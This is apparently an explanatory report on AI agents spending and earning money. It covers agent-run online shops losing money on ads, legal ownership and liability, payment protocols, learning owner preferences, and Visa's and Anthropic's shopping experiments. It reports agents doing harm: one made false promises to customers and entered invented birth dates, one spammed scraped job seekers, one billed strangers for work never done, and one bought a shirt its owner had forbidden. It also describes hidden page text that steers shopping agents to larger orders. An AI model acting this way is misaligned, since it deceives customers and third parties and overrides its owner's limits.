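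Neon needed the least help and completed tasks that the other models passed to a person. It was also the least truthful. It promised customers things it didn't yet have, and it twice entered invented dates of birth in sign-up forms. Fable refused to do that, calling it "a false statement about identity". An owner may like an agent that completes every sign-up form, but accounts opened with false details could be closed later, perhaps with money in them.

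### Why the advertising lost money

All twelve sales came through Google Ads, where a business pays each time someone clicks on its advert. Leaving aside the cost of making the product,

profit per click = conversion rate × average sale − price of a click

The conversion rate is the share of clicks that end in a purchase. Fable's was 1.7%, and its average sale was $698 ÷ 11 = $63.45, so each click brought in an average of 0.017 × $63.45 = $1.08. Faisal gives about 4% as typical for shops that humans run. At that rate, each click would have brought in $2.54.

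The published totals give an estimate of what Fable paid per click. It made eleven sales, and 1.7% of clicks led to a sale, so it got about 650 clicks. Its five businesses lost $1,013 on revenue of $698, so they spent about $1,711. Astra had no revenue and lost $89 per business, of which $65 went on adverts and $24 on everything else. If Fable's other costs were similar, it spent about $1,590 on adverts, or roughly $2.46 a click, which is about $1.38 more than the average revenue from each click.

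Fable paid about $145 in advertising for each customer, who then spent $63 on average. At a typical conversion rate of 4%, the businesses would have roughly broken even, with sales exceeding advertising costs by eight cents a click but not covering the other costs. To make a real profit, Fable would also have needed cheaper clicks or more expensive products.

Revenue per click varies widely between products. At a 1.7% conversion rate, a $169 funeral programme brings in $2.87 a click, enough to pay for the advert, while a $79 permit report brings in $1.34. The small sales, which averaged about $9 each, would bring in 15 cents. On these figures the funeral business should have done best, but it lost the most, so it either paid much more than average for its clicks or persuaded far fewer visitors to buy.

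Bad luck probably doesn't explain the low conversion rate, because a 4% rate would produce about 26 sales from 650 clicks, and chance would almost never reduce that to 11. But the comparison isn't quite fair to Fable, since most human-run shops have been open longer than three days, have reviews, and have had time to drop the adverts that don't work. A new shop run by a person might also convert fewer than 4% of its visitors in its first week.

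The same arithmetic rules out buying visitors for the household's kitchen website. The site earns 2.8 cents a visit in the example, so at $2.46 a click it would lose almost all of what it paid for each click. An agent can only profit from this kind of advertising if it sells something fairly expensive or finds customers who come back.

### What 77 hours can show

Three days is a short time to judge a business. A shop can sensibly lose money on its first customers if some of them return or recommend it, but the test ended before that could happen and before search engines could send many free visitors. November 30 was Cyber Monday, one of the busiest days of the year for online shopping. Many other shops were advertising too, which may have raised the price of clicks, but the timing must also have helped the Christmas businesses.

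Five businesses per model are too few to rank the models with any confidence. Without the funeral business, Fable's average loss would have been about $128 instead of $203. Four more funeral orders at the same price, with no extra costs, would have put Fable ahead of Astra. Astra's lack of sales is weak evidence too. If Astra paid the same per click as Fable, its $325 of adverts bought about 130 visits. At Fable's conversion rate, that many visits would produce two sales on average, and none about one time in ten.

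The ranking also rewards inaction, since an agent that left all $5,000 in the bank would have beaten all three models. That makes some sense for an owner. Someone with $1,000 to spare is better off with an agent that declines to open a bad shop than with one that loses $203. But an agent that never spends can't pay for coffee and soap either. These results show only that Astra kept its spending low when all the businesses were losing money. A longer test would show whether it can recognize a business worth investing in.

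The losses also leave out computing, which may have cost more than everything else combined. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They had no revenue and spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on running the models, or $400 per agent. At that rate, the computing for Andon Labs' fifteen businesses would have cost $6,000, more than twice their reported losses. The two tests used different models and workloads, so the true figure could be far from this.

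### Why simulated profits did not carry over

In Vending-Bench 2, the software uses the price, season, weather and day of the week to calculate how many customers buy each day. An agent can lose sales by charging too much or running out of stock, but it never has to make anyone aware that the machine exists. The online businesses had to pay for every visitor, and the advertising cost more than the visitors spent.

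Bottleneck Labs' agents had the same problem and no rule against unsolicited messages. Grok 4.5 collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers from an online forum and sent them advertising. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then billed strangers $12,431 for work it had never done. The company cancelled the invoices at once. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier Bottleneck Labs test in which an agent took over a phone app with 61 users. The agent made several useful changes to the code and spent much of the day looking for a way to reach more people. After 24 hours, the app had 66 users and no new revenue.

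Fixed costs differ just as much. The simulated machine costs $2 a day, while Andon Market's rent is about $250 a day. A vending machine can recover from a buying mistake in a week, but a shop with rent and wages to pay may never earn back the same loss.

The simulation also gives the agent accurate information. Deliveries enter the inventory automatically, and the agent can look up what it has. Luna has to work from photographs, and it mistook an electrical cover fixed to the floor for a loose coaster and repeatedly asked staff to remove it. Mona ordered eggs without asking its baristas, who knew there was no stove. Part of the gap may come from the models, because Sonnet 4.6, which runs the shop, isn't among the ten best on the leaderboard. But weaker models can't explain the gap for the online businesses, which used some of the strongest available.

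Finding customers seems to be the main obstacle. The office vending machines handle real money and goods, and their customers are unusually keen to cheat them, yet the machines were making a profit by the end of 2025. Like the simulated machine, they have people walking past who already want a snack. Agents also do much better in the Remote Labor Index, where a client has already commissioned the work.

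An owner who already has customers, such as a baker whose regulars order online, could therefore gain more from an agent than someone starting from nothing. At Fable's prices and conversion rate, the household's $200 would buy about 81 clicks and one or two sales, worth $88.

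## Giving the agent money: ownership, payment and liability

The $200 in the invented household still belongs to the owner after the agent receives it, and so does anything the agent earns with it. Software isn't a legal person, so it can't own money, owe debts, sign a lease in its own name or appear in court. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that an agent may be able to move money and negotiate terms, but existing US law can't hold it responsible when something goes wrong. A supplier with an unpaid bill has to claim the money from the person or company that deployed the agent.

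### Whose money it is

"The agent's money" is therefore shorthand for a budget. A company's marketing department also has a budget but owns nothing, and the company can take the money back. If the agent's owner switches it off, the owner keeps the balance, and if the owner goes bankrupt, creditors can claim it. With a cryptocurrency wallet, legal ownership may be of little use, because only someone who has the secret key can spend the money. If the agent has the only copy of the key and someone deletes its files, the owner still owns the money but can't spend it.

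The owner also owes the tax. In the United States, a person who makes money from a website is usually self-employed. Once these earnings reach $400 a year, the person owes self-employment tax of 15.3% on most of the profit. Suppose the household's kitchen website makes $60 a month after paying for the AI model and hosting, which is enough to cover the supplies. The self-employment tax on that $720 a year is about $100, and the owner owes income tax as well. If the agent follows its instruction and spends every dollar on coffee and soap, the owner has to pay the tax with other money. The owner can deduct the costs of the model and hosting, but not the coffee. A better instruction would have told the agent to set aside part of the income for tax.

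The owner could also set up a company to run the website. The company would own the earnings and owe the debts, and if the business failed, creditors could normally claim only the company's assets. Setting up a company makes sense if the agent orders stock or hires people. It is probably too much paperwork for a website that earns $60 a month, and it doesn't protect the owner from liability for a lease they have personally guaranteed.

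### How software binds its owner

When the agent clicks "buy", the shop gets a contract with the owner, even if the owner isn't involved at the time. In the US, the state rules for this come from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law on electronic contracts written long before shopping agents existed. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. New York is still covered by the federal E-SIGN Act, which deals with many of the same issues.

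The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or answer a transaction "without review or action by an individual". The definition doesn't require intelligence, so a system that reorders a factory's screws qualifies, and the Brita pitcher that orders its own filters probably does too. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI shopping agents could also qualify and can probably make binding purchases for their users.

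The Act, as enacted in Maine, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". It also lets an electronic agent form a contract with a person. So if the household's agent orders a filter from a shop's computer at three in the morning, the owner owes the price. The Act leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law, and it doesn't settle what happens when the agent agrees to something its owner had forbidden.

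The Future of Privacy Forum reads the Act as also letting people cancel a transaction made through an agent if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error, even one they made themselves. Companies can't remove this right in their terms of service, which is one reason many agents still ask for confirmation before they buy.

The clause may not help the household much, though. Its wording covers an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a customer who types 10 instead of 1 into a shop's order form. If the household's own agent orders ten filters, the owner never dealt with the shop's software, and a court could decide that the clause doesn't apply. Even if it applies, the customer has to report the error promptly, try to return the goods and not have used them.

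GLEIF (2026), a Swiss foundation that oversees a worldwide system of identification codes for companies, also thinks existing law can assign responsibility for agents' payments. It says the missing pieces are practical tools for showing that someone gave an agent authority and for providing reliable evidence in a dispute. GLEIF has an interest in this conclusion because identification is its business, but several of the disputes described below do depend on evidence that nobody has.

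### Four ways to fund an agent

The owner is responsible for what the agent buys, so how much a mistake can cost depends largely on how the owner gives the agent money. The table compares four ways to do this under US rules.

| Funding | Most the agent can spend | What the owner may get back |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credit card | The whole credit limit | Charges that count as unauthorized or as billing errors |
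| Capped virtual card | The cap, each time it renews | The same as for the card behind it |
| Prepaid balance | The balance | Unauthorized charges, if the owner reports them in time |
| Stablecoin wallet | The balance | Whatever the recipient agrees to send back |

Sharing a credit card is the easiest option to set up, but it exposes the most money. US law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorized use to $50, but if the owner gave the agent the card, the agent's charges may well count as authorized. The agent can also enter the real card number on a fake shop's website.

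A virtual card gives the agent a substitute card number with limits attached. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* describes an arrangement in which each set of card credentials works for only one agent, and the user sets spending caps, approval thresholds and restrictions on merchants. An owner should check whether a cap applies to each purchase or to the month's total. A cap of $60 a month limits the loss to $720 a year, but a cap of $12 per purchase, with no monthly limit, would let a malfunctioning agent buy a $12 filter every hour and spend $288 a day.

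With a prepaid balance, the agent can spend only what the owner has loaded. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-checking company Nametag, similarly advises opening a separate checking account with a limited balance and turning on instant alerts. The alerts matter because, under US rules for debit payments, how much a customer can lose depends on how quickly they report a problem. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it loses at most $50. A slower customer can lose $500, or more if they ignore a bank statement for over 60 days. People who delegate their shopping may also rarely read their statements.

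A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to exchange each coin for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. Stablecoins are attractive for agents because spending them takes only the secret key, with no bank account or passport. But no card company can reverse a payment. Some issuers can freeze coins, but they generally do this for police and courts, not for a buyer who received a faulty product.

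An agent can promise to pay more than its spending cap. An agent with $60 can order $600 of coffee on 30 days' credit, or sign up for a year of deliveries. When the card declines, the seller can claim the rest from the owner. The owner can tell the agent never to buy on credit, but no bank enforces that instruction.

### One payment in ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched a payment service for its agents on November 13, 2026, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa as partners. The service started with ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States and with "dots", the company's personal agents, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Suppose the household's owner has such an agent, and it has found a filter for $11.

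The owner added a credit card to the wallet some weeks ago. The agent now prepares the order, and the owner's phone shows the items, the total and the card. The owner approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what the owner has allowed the agent to buy. The card network issues a payment token only after this approval. The token substitutes for the real card and has its own number, security code and expiry date. The network charges the $11 to the real card, and neither the agent nor the shop sees that card's details. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) adds that the owner buys directly from the shop, which remains responsible for delivery and returns.

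The token protects the owner against theft of the card details, and the scan protects against purchases the owner has never seen. Neither ensures that the filter fits the pitcher. If the owner glances at "water filter, $11" and touches the sensor, the record proves that the owner approved that filter, which could help the shop more than the owner in a dispute. Users keep their card's normal protections for eligible disputes with businesses, such as those over a defective item, but a working filter made for a different pitcher isn't defective.

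For now, an agent can't buy a filter for an owner who is in the hospital without a phone, because every purchase needs a scan. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over whole purchases, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. OpenAI currently takes no cut of purchases, so it doesn't earn more when its agents choose an expensive filter, though that could change.

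### Proving a standing instruction

If nobody is there to touch a sensor, the shop needs other proof that the owner wanted the purchase. AP2, the protocol Google started, provides it through signed digital documents called mandates. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the shop receives a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and the companies that handle the payment receive a payment mandate, which covers how the agent may pay. Both are "open" while they contain only the owner's conditions, and the agent "closes" them by filling in a particular order.

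For the household's filter, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The owner asks for a new filter when the old one runs out, for at most $12. The agent repeats back what it has understood and drafts the open mandates.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the drafts to the owner. This is a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model, so the agent can't alter what the owner sees. The owner confirms with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates. They include a code, the agent's public key, that lets others recognize the agent's signature later.
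3. The owner leaves. Weeks later, the agent finds a suitable filter, and the shop signs a checkout document with the item and the price.
4. The agent closes the mandates for this order and signs them with its own key.
5. The company that holds the owner's card details checks the payment against the owner's conditions and issues a payment token.
6. The shop checks the order against the conditions. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order, and both send back signed receipts.

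A short code computed from the checkout document links all the records. If someone later changed the price from $11 to $21, the code would no longer match. AP2 is designed on the assumption that the agent could be an attacker, so ordinary software must perform all the checks. The agent can't present another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the last one, which keeps it from approving several orders on one permission. Mandates should expire as soon as the task allows, and the shop sees only the conditions it needs for its check.

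The weak point is the first step, where the agent turns the owner's words into conditions. The specification doesn't define how the agent does this. If the agent writes down the wrong model number, every later check succeeds, and the signatures prove that the owner agreed to the wrong filter. The owner could catch the error on the trusted surface, but only by reading the model number carefully weeks before the purchase. If a request is vague, the shop can refuse to proceed until the owner comes back and confirms the order, which turns the purchase into an ordinary one with approval.

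AP2 lets the agent's provider sign the mandates in the owner's place if the shop trusts that provider. Owners then don't need their own keys, but the main evidence in a dispute comes from a company that may have caused the mistake.

Few owners could have relied on any of this in 2026. In late July, Lumar (2026), which sells website analysis software, found early pilots and long lists of partners, but no verified use of AP2 by third parties in real shops.

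OpenAI and the payment company Stripe have a different protocol, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which mainly carries orders and payments from ChatGPT to shops. According to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the buyer saves a payment method in ChatGPT, and the shop's payment processor receives the details along with limits on their use. The processor returns a single-use token, which OpenAI passes to the shop to complete the sale. The limits restrict what a stolen or misused token can pay for. AP2 goes further by giving the shop signed evidence of the conditions the owner set.

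The x402 protocol lets an agent pay for individual web pages or pieces of data without a shopping basket. It is named after 402, the web status code for "Payment Required". When an agent requests a page or some data, the server replies with a price, the agent sends a signed payment, usually in stablecoins, and the server delivers. The household's agent could use it to pay half a cent for a source it needs for an article. Mastercard is also preparing for very small payments in very large numbers, according to American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*. An x402 payment doesn't by itself show that the owner permitted it, but an agent can combine x402 with AP2. AP2's developers have published a sample in which x402 moves the money and AP2's mandates prove the owner's permission.

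### When the agent buys the wrong item

None of these protocols specifies who pays for a mistake. AP2's developers say it could be the user, the agent's developer, the shop or the payment companies, and they offer evidence that could help the card networks decide.

If the agent buys a filter that doesn't fit the pitcher and the shop won't take it back, the owner will usually bear the loss. Kiplinger compares the agent to someone who borrows a credit card and buys the wrong thing. The bank still considers the payment authorized by the cardholder. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that federal rules let customers challenge unauthorized charges and certain billing errors, but that banks warn a misunderstanding by an authorized agent may be neither.

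*AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) names Citi, PNC and Citizens as banks whose terms make customers liable for what agents do with their accounts. These terms may not be enforceable, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and bank transfers, and a bank can't take away a customer's rights under that law by contract. So the terms matter only if the law itself puts the loss on the customer.

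The law does so when the customer gave the card or password to another person, who then made the payment. It's unclear whether this rule covers an agent, which is software rather than a person. The Consumer Bankers Association, which lobbies for banks, lists how this Act and the Truth in Lending Act, which covers credit cards, apply to agents among the potential gaps in the law. Their application to agents is less certain than the banks' own terms. In December 2026, California was examining whether such terms are unfair to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

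Card networks have their own dispute rules on top of the law. Visa's Forestell told Fortune (2026) in June that Visa would keep asking whether the customer meant to make the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. The difficult disputes are those where the answer to both is yes but "something happened in the middle". The wrong filter is one of these, since the owner wanted a filter and the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered. Visa is changing the data it collects with each token to deal with such cases, but has not promised that the customer will win them.

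American Express has promised more. *The next generation of commerce*, its April 2026 announcement, describes a future service that will protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, but only if the agent is registered and has sent American Express the customer's authenticated purchase intent. The promise carried little financial risk at the time because agents were still making few purchases, as Fortune (2026) noted.

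For an $11 filter, the right to return it matters more than any of this. In the European Union and the UK, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though perishable goods and some others are exempt. The household would lose at most the postage. The United States has no general rule like this, so an American owner depends on the shop's returns policy.

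### When a seller deceives the agent

Suppose a shop sells a cheap copy as the pitcher maker's own filter, and the agent buys it. The shop should bear this loss, as it would if it had misled a person. The owner can demand a refund or dispute the card charge because the goods don't match the description. If the shop has disappeared, an owner who paid by card may still get the money back through the dispute, but one who paid in stablecoins almost certainly won't. AP2's signed checkout would make it harder for the shop to deny what it sold, but it may not include the claims on the product page that led the agent to buy.

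A seller could also deceive the software, for example by hiding a line of text in the page that human visitors can't see and that instructs agents to order the pack of ten. The household would then receive ten genuine filters that match their description, so it couldn't dispute the charge on the usual grounds. A court might well treat the hidden text as fraud, but the owner would have to discover the text and then, after the seller had deleted it, prove that it had existed.

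The owner could also blame the agent's provider for supplying an agent that was so easy to fool. Many providers' terms make the user responsible for purchases. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court could refuse to enforce a clause that puts all the responsibility on the user, under a contract-law doctrine against grossly unfair terms. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question of who answers to consumers "wide open."

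A thief who takes over the owner's shopping account can deceive the agent by posing as the owner. These purchases are unauthorized, so the owner has a much better legal claim than with the wrong filter, but the claim is again hard to prove. As Painter told Kiplinger, shops often don't recheck a customer's identity after the first login, so the thief's orders look to the shop like the owner's.

### When the agent exceeds its limit

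If the agent tries to pay $30 with a card capped at $12, the payment fails and nobody loses anything. If an AP2 mandate sets the limit instead, the shop and the company that holds the card details should both reject the order. If they let it through, they have skipped a check that the protocol requires. The owner then has a strong argument for a refund, but AP2 doesn't guarantee one.

The owner's position is much worse if the limit exists only in a message to the agent. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by the researcher Aashis Luitel, describes an owner who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop can show that the order came through the owner's account, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment company has a record of the charge. The records are accurate, but nothing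 in them connects the charge to the task. The shop accepted the order because the account access the owner had given the agent weeks earlier still worked.

Banks have the same problem. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that speakers at a banking conference in November discussed how a bank could verify what a shopper had delegated. The bank may see only what the agent spent. In the shirt example, the agent's provider holds the owner's best evidence and has little reason to volunteer it if the owner might then ask it for the money.

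If an employer gives outsiders good reason to believe that a human buyer may place orders, the employer has to pay for them, even if it had privately told the buyer not to place them. Lawyers call this apparent authority. The employer can then claim the money from the buyer. US credit card law likewise doesn't count a charge as unauthorized if the person who made it had apparent authority. If the same rule applied to the shirt, the shop would keep its $30 or less, and the owner would be left with a claim against software that owns nothing. The owner would have to turn to the provider instead, and lawyers still disagree about whether the law of agency applies to AI agents.

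The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would improve the evidence. It would generally require agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, and would have a federal agency find or develop standards for verifying that a user gave an agent authority. Luitel objects that the bill doesn't expressly require records that link the instruction, the agent's actions and the payment across companies, which the owner of the shirt needs. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), providers would also have duties to their users that no contract could remove. These duties cover data use, privacy and cybersecurity, so an unwanted shirt probably wouldn't breach them.

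A spending cap of $30 wouldn't have prevented that purchase either, because the shirt cost less. The owner would have been safe only if the agent had been unable to pay at all while it was searching.

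## Telling the agent what its owner wants

A spending cap limits how much an agent can waste, but an agent with $600 and the request "buy a good television" still has to work out which television its owner would like. The request specifies little beyond the kind of product. The owner may have a narrow alcove, a child with a games console and a strong dislike of shops that refuse returns, without having mentioned any of this.

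Suppose 320 televisions are on sale and the owner has five unstated needs, each of which rules out half of the remaining sets, so that ten suit the owner. An agent that knows none of the needs and picks at random has about a 3% chance of buying one of those ten. Even if it learns three of the needs, 40 sets remain and its chance rises to only 25%.

Asking the owner doesn't always help, because the owner may not have an answer yet. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) uses a distinction from economics between preferences that buyers can state at once, such as a price or a size, and those they discover only after seeing examples or getting an explanation. For instance, a buyer may need an explanation to know which video format their old recordings require. In a small study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent and answered questions about ten of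 its features. All of them needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Examples then produced a preference in 85% of cases, and explanations did so in 75%.

### Four ways to fill the gap

An owner can write down criteria, be interviewed before the search, let the agent study past purchases, or answer questions during the search.

| Method | Works best when | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
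| Written criteria | The owner knows the product | The owner leaves out a need |
| Interview | Many purchases depend on the same tastes | The owner has never thought about the question |
| Past purchases | The household buys the same goods again | The agent repeats a purchase the owner needed only once |
| Questions during the search | The product is new to the owner | The agent asks too much, or about the wrong things |

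Written criteria work well if they are explicit. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested seven models on 662 shopping tasks built from real Amazon products. Average accuracy was 51.8% when the request left at most one of the customer's needs as a hint, and 27.2% when it left three or more. Adding needs that the request stated outright did not cause a similar drop. An owner should therefore write "at most 40 inches wide" instead of "for a small alcove".

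But people can be wrong about their own criteria. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) had 388 participants either write down their preferences or spend five minutes being interviewed by GPT-4. GPT-4 then used the descriptions and interviews to predict each person's decisions in new cases, such as which articles they would read or which email addresses a web form should accept. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or co.uk and later accepted one ending in .edu. Interviews made of yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written descriptions in all three topics tested, although one of the three differences could have been due to chance. Participants generally found the interviews no more tiring than writing. The experiment didn't involve shopping, and GPT-4 is now a very old model, but people probably haven't got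 better at describing what they want.

An agent can learn from past purchases without any effort from the owner, and for things like coffee and soap they are a good guide. In the household data used by *TwinStore* (2026), a simulation of shoppers, repeat purchases make up 73% of a real shopping trip. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) found that a model predicts a customer's choices better when it sees that customer's earlier ones, and that seeing more of them generally improves its predictions further.

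Agents make much poorer use of a purchase history when the request is vague. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 5,648 real shopping sessions from a video platform with a built-in shop, where customers had 18 past orders on average. The models had to guess which of the products a customer had viewed was the one they bought. They did well when they saw the customer's last search, such as "oversized long-sleeve", but badly when they saw the first, such as "campus ootd" (short for "outfit of the day"). Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models' failure to use the history. The history itself may also be of little help. For a television, it may hold one purchase from eight years ago. It also shows only what the owner bought, not how well it worked, so a filter that leaked for two months looks the same as one that never leaked.

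During the search, an agent can see what is on sale, so it can ask about the differences that matter and show examples. Some preferences can only come up at this stage. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test with simulated customers, includes a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in shoes but wants them once the agent mentions a pair that has them. Other customers want something out of stock and have to settle for the next best thing. The best of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a customer's preferences less than 30% of the time. Prompting the models to consider what information they were missing made no real difference.

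Saracay and colleagues found a similar weakness in slightly newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the customer's full preferences from the start, but customers ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time after a conversation of up to five turns. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but none explained technical features without being asked. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things customers had already said clearly. These customers were simulated too, and better models existed by December 2026.

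When an agent asks its questions seems to matter less than what it asks. In the tests by Du and colleagues, OpenAI's models asked almost immediately, while Claude Opus 4.6 searched at length first and asked the customer questions in only a minority of tasks. The models that asked early were no better at meeting needs the customer hadn't stated. An agent could also choose its questions to favour a seller, for example by asking only about features that one brand has.

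### An instruction for the water filter

For a filter, the owner can cover nearly everything in writing and leave only a few questions for later. *RealWorldShop* (2026), a test of shopping assistants, instructs its agent to keep hard constraints separate from softer preferences and to keep track of what is still uncertain. A household could divide its own instruction in the same way:

> Keep the kitchen pitcher supplied with filters by ordering one when the current filter has ten days left. The seller must list the filter as fitting the model number in the attached photo and accept returns for 30 days. The total must be at most $12, including tax and delivery, and the filter must arrive before the old one runs out. Buy one filter, with no subscription. Among filters that meet these limits, I care most about removing the taste of chlorine, then about getting the same filter as last time, unless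 I told you it leaked. Last, I'd pay up to $2 more for the pitcher maker's own filter, within the $12. Ask me before buying if no filter meets all the limits, if reviews disagree with the seller about whether it fits, or if an unrated seller wants less than half of what I paid last time. Don't ask me about anything else. When you ask, suggest one option and tell me what is wrong with it. If I don't answer, don't buy.

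Someone could check afterwards whether the agent kept to each limit. The preferences need an order because the agent will sometimes have to give one up, and the $2 is what one of them is worth to the owner. The last sentence is there because an agent that asks about packaging every two months saves the owner very little work.

The rule for when to ask draws on *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), which argues that a good match isn't enough to justify buying without asking. The decision also depends on whether the product information settles the owner's concern, whether the owner can return the item, how the price compares with what the owner normally accepts, and whether there is real time pressure. For example, an agent may still need to ask before buying a filter that matches every preference if an unknown seller offers it at an oddly low price.

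Writing the rule down doesn't guarantee that the agent follows it. Shimizu and colleagues tested sixteen models and found some that bought even after noting that important product information was missing. A simple learning program did better with examples. After seeing 30 to 40 of a person's decisions about when an agent may buy, it predicted that person's other decisions with a median score of 0.79 out of 1. A household that buys six filters a year would need at least five years to make 30 decisions, so the owner would have to supply examples by judging invented purchases.

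### Visa's test of 22 shopping agents

In autumn 2026, Visa tested how well agents find out what a customer hasn't said. It ran 22 models from 12 AI developers through 15 scenarios that involved buying a television, a laptop or a personal care appliance (Visa, 2026). Each model tried each scenario three times, for a total of 990 runs. The customer was another AI agent, which had a list of needs, such as a 30-day return window, and volunteered only some of them (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*).

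In one scenario, the customer wants a new television, mentions a brand that a relative recommended, and has a membership with a supplier. The agent has to find out the budget, which video format the customer needs for family videos, and that someone will play games on the set. To pass, it must find every need on the list and then make the right decision, which may be to buy nothing.

Agents passed 57.2% of the runs. The two best, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder, passed 82.2%, and the worst passed 28.9%. A Claude agent came third with 76%, and an OpenAI agent came sixth with 64%. More expensive models did better on average, but the five that cost the most to run still failed about a third of the time.

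Many of the failures began when the agent didn't ask about something the customer needed. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) gives the example of agents that didn't ask whether the television had to work for gaming. Not asking about the budget or the family videos can cause the same kind of failure. Other agents misunderstood what the customer wanted. Visa's announcement doesn't break the failures down by cause, but it does compare models by how many hidden needs they uncovered. The five that uncovered the most passed 70.2% of their runs, and the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because an agent that misses a need fails even if it buys a suitable television. For the same reason, somewhat more than 57% of these customers might have been content with the result.

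About 54% of the failed runs, or 23% of all runs, still ended in a purchase. In those runs, a real owner would have lost the price of a television, at least until they could return it. The other failures would mostly have wasted the owner's time.

The agents were also inconsistent, succeeding in all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2% of the time. That is higher than the 19% expected if every attempt independently had the same 57.2% chance of success, so some models must handle some scenarios fairly reliably. Even so, an owner whose agent has bought one good laptop can't assume it would succeed at the same task again.

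Real customers might be harder to serve than simulated ones. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with the real people in 374 sales conversations. Real people who ended up not buying showed resistance at 25.1% of the points checked, while their simulated versions showed it at only 13.5%. An agent that asks a dozen questions may do well with a patient simulated customer but lose a real one after the fourth question. Visa sells services for purchases by agents, but a failure rate of 43% does little to promote them.

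### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for second-hand goods among 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and couldn't consult their owners once trading had begun.

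The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic found it a bit uncanny that Claude had such an accurate model of his preferences. But a shopping agent also needs information about what its owner already has, and one more interview question could have provided it.

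The participants didn't know that Anthropic was running four versions of the market at the same time, with the same people and goods. Only one version led to real exchanges. In two versions, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model.

Many items sold in more than one version of the experiment, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. On average, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so Haiku, the weaker model, cost its owner 12% or 13% on a typical deal. In one of the largest differences, the same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Opus also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku.

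The participants barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that it favoured neither side, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. Random choices would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

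Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't help either. Some participants asked for a friendly negotiator, while another wanted the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, which explained almost all of the difference. This suggests that giving an agent a specific price is more useful than telling it what tone to take, although people with better things to sell may have asked for more. Anthropic notes that a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that the way people prompt their agents does affect the results.

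The sample limits how far these findings generalize. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, spending their employer's money and trading with colleagues, and nobody was trying to cheat the agents. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. A survey that small could easily have missed a modest difference in satisfaction, so the experiment doesn't prove that owners never notice a weak agent. The price differences may also be overestimated, because they come only from completed deals and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

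### How an owner could detect a bad agent

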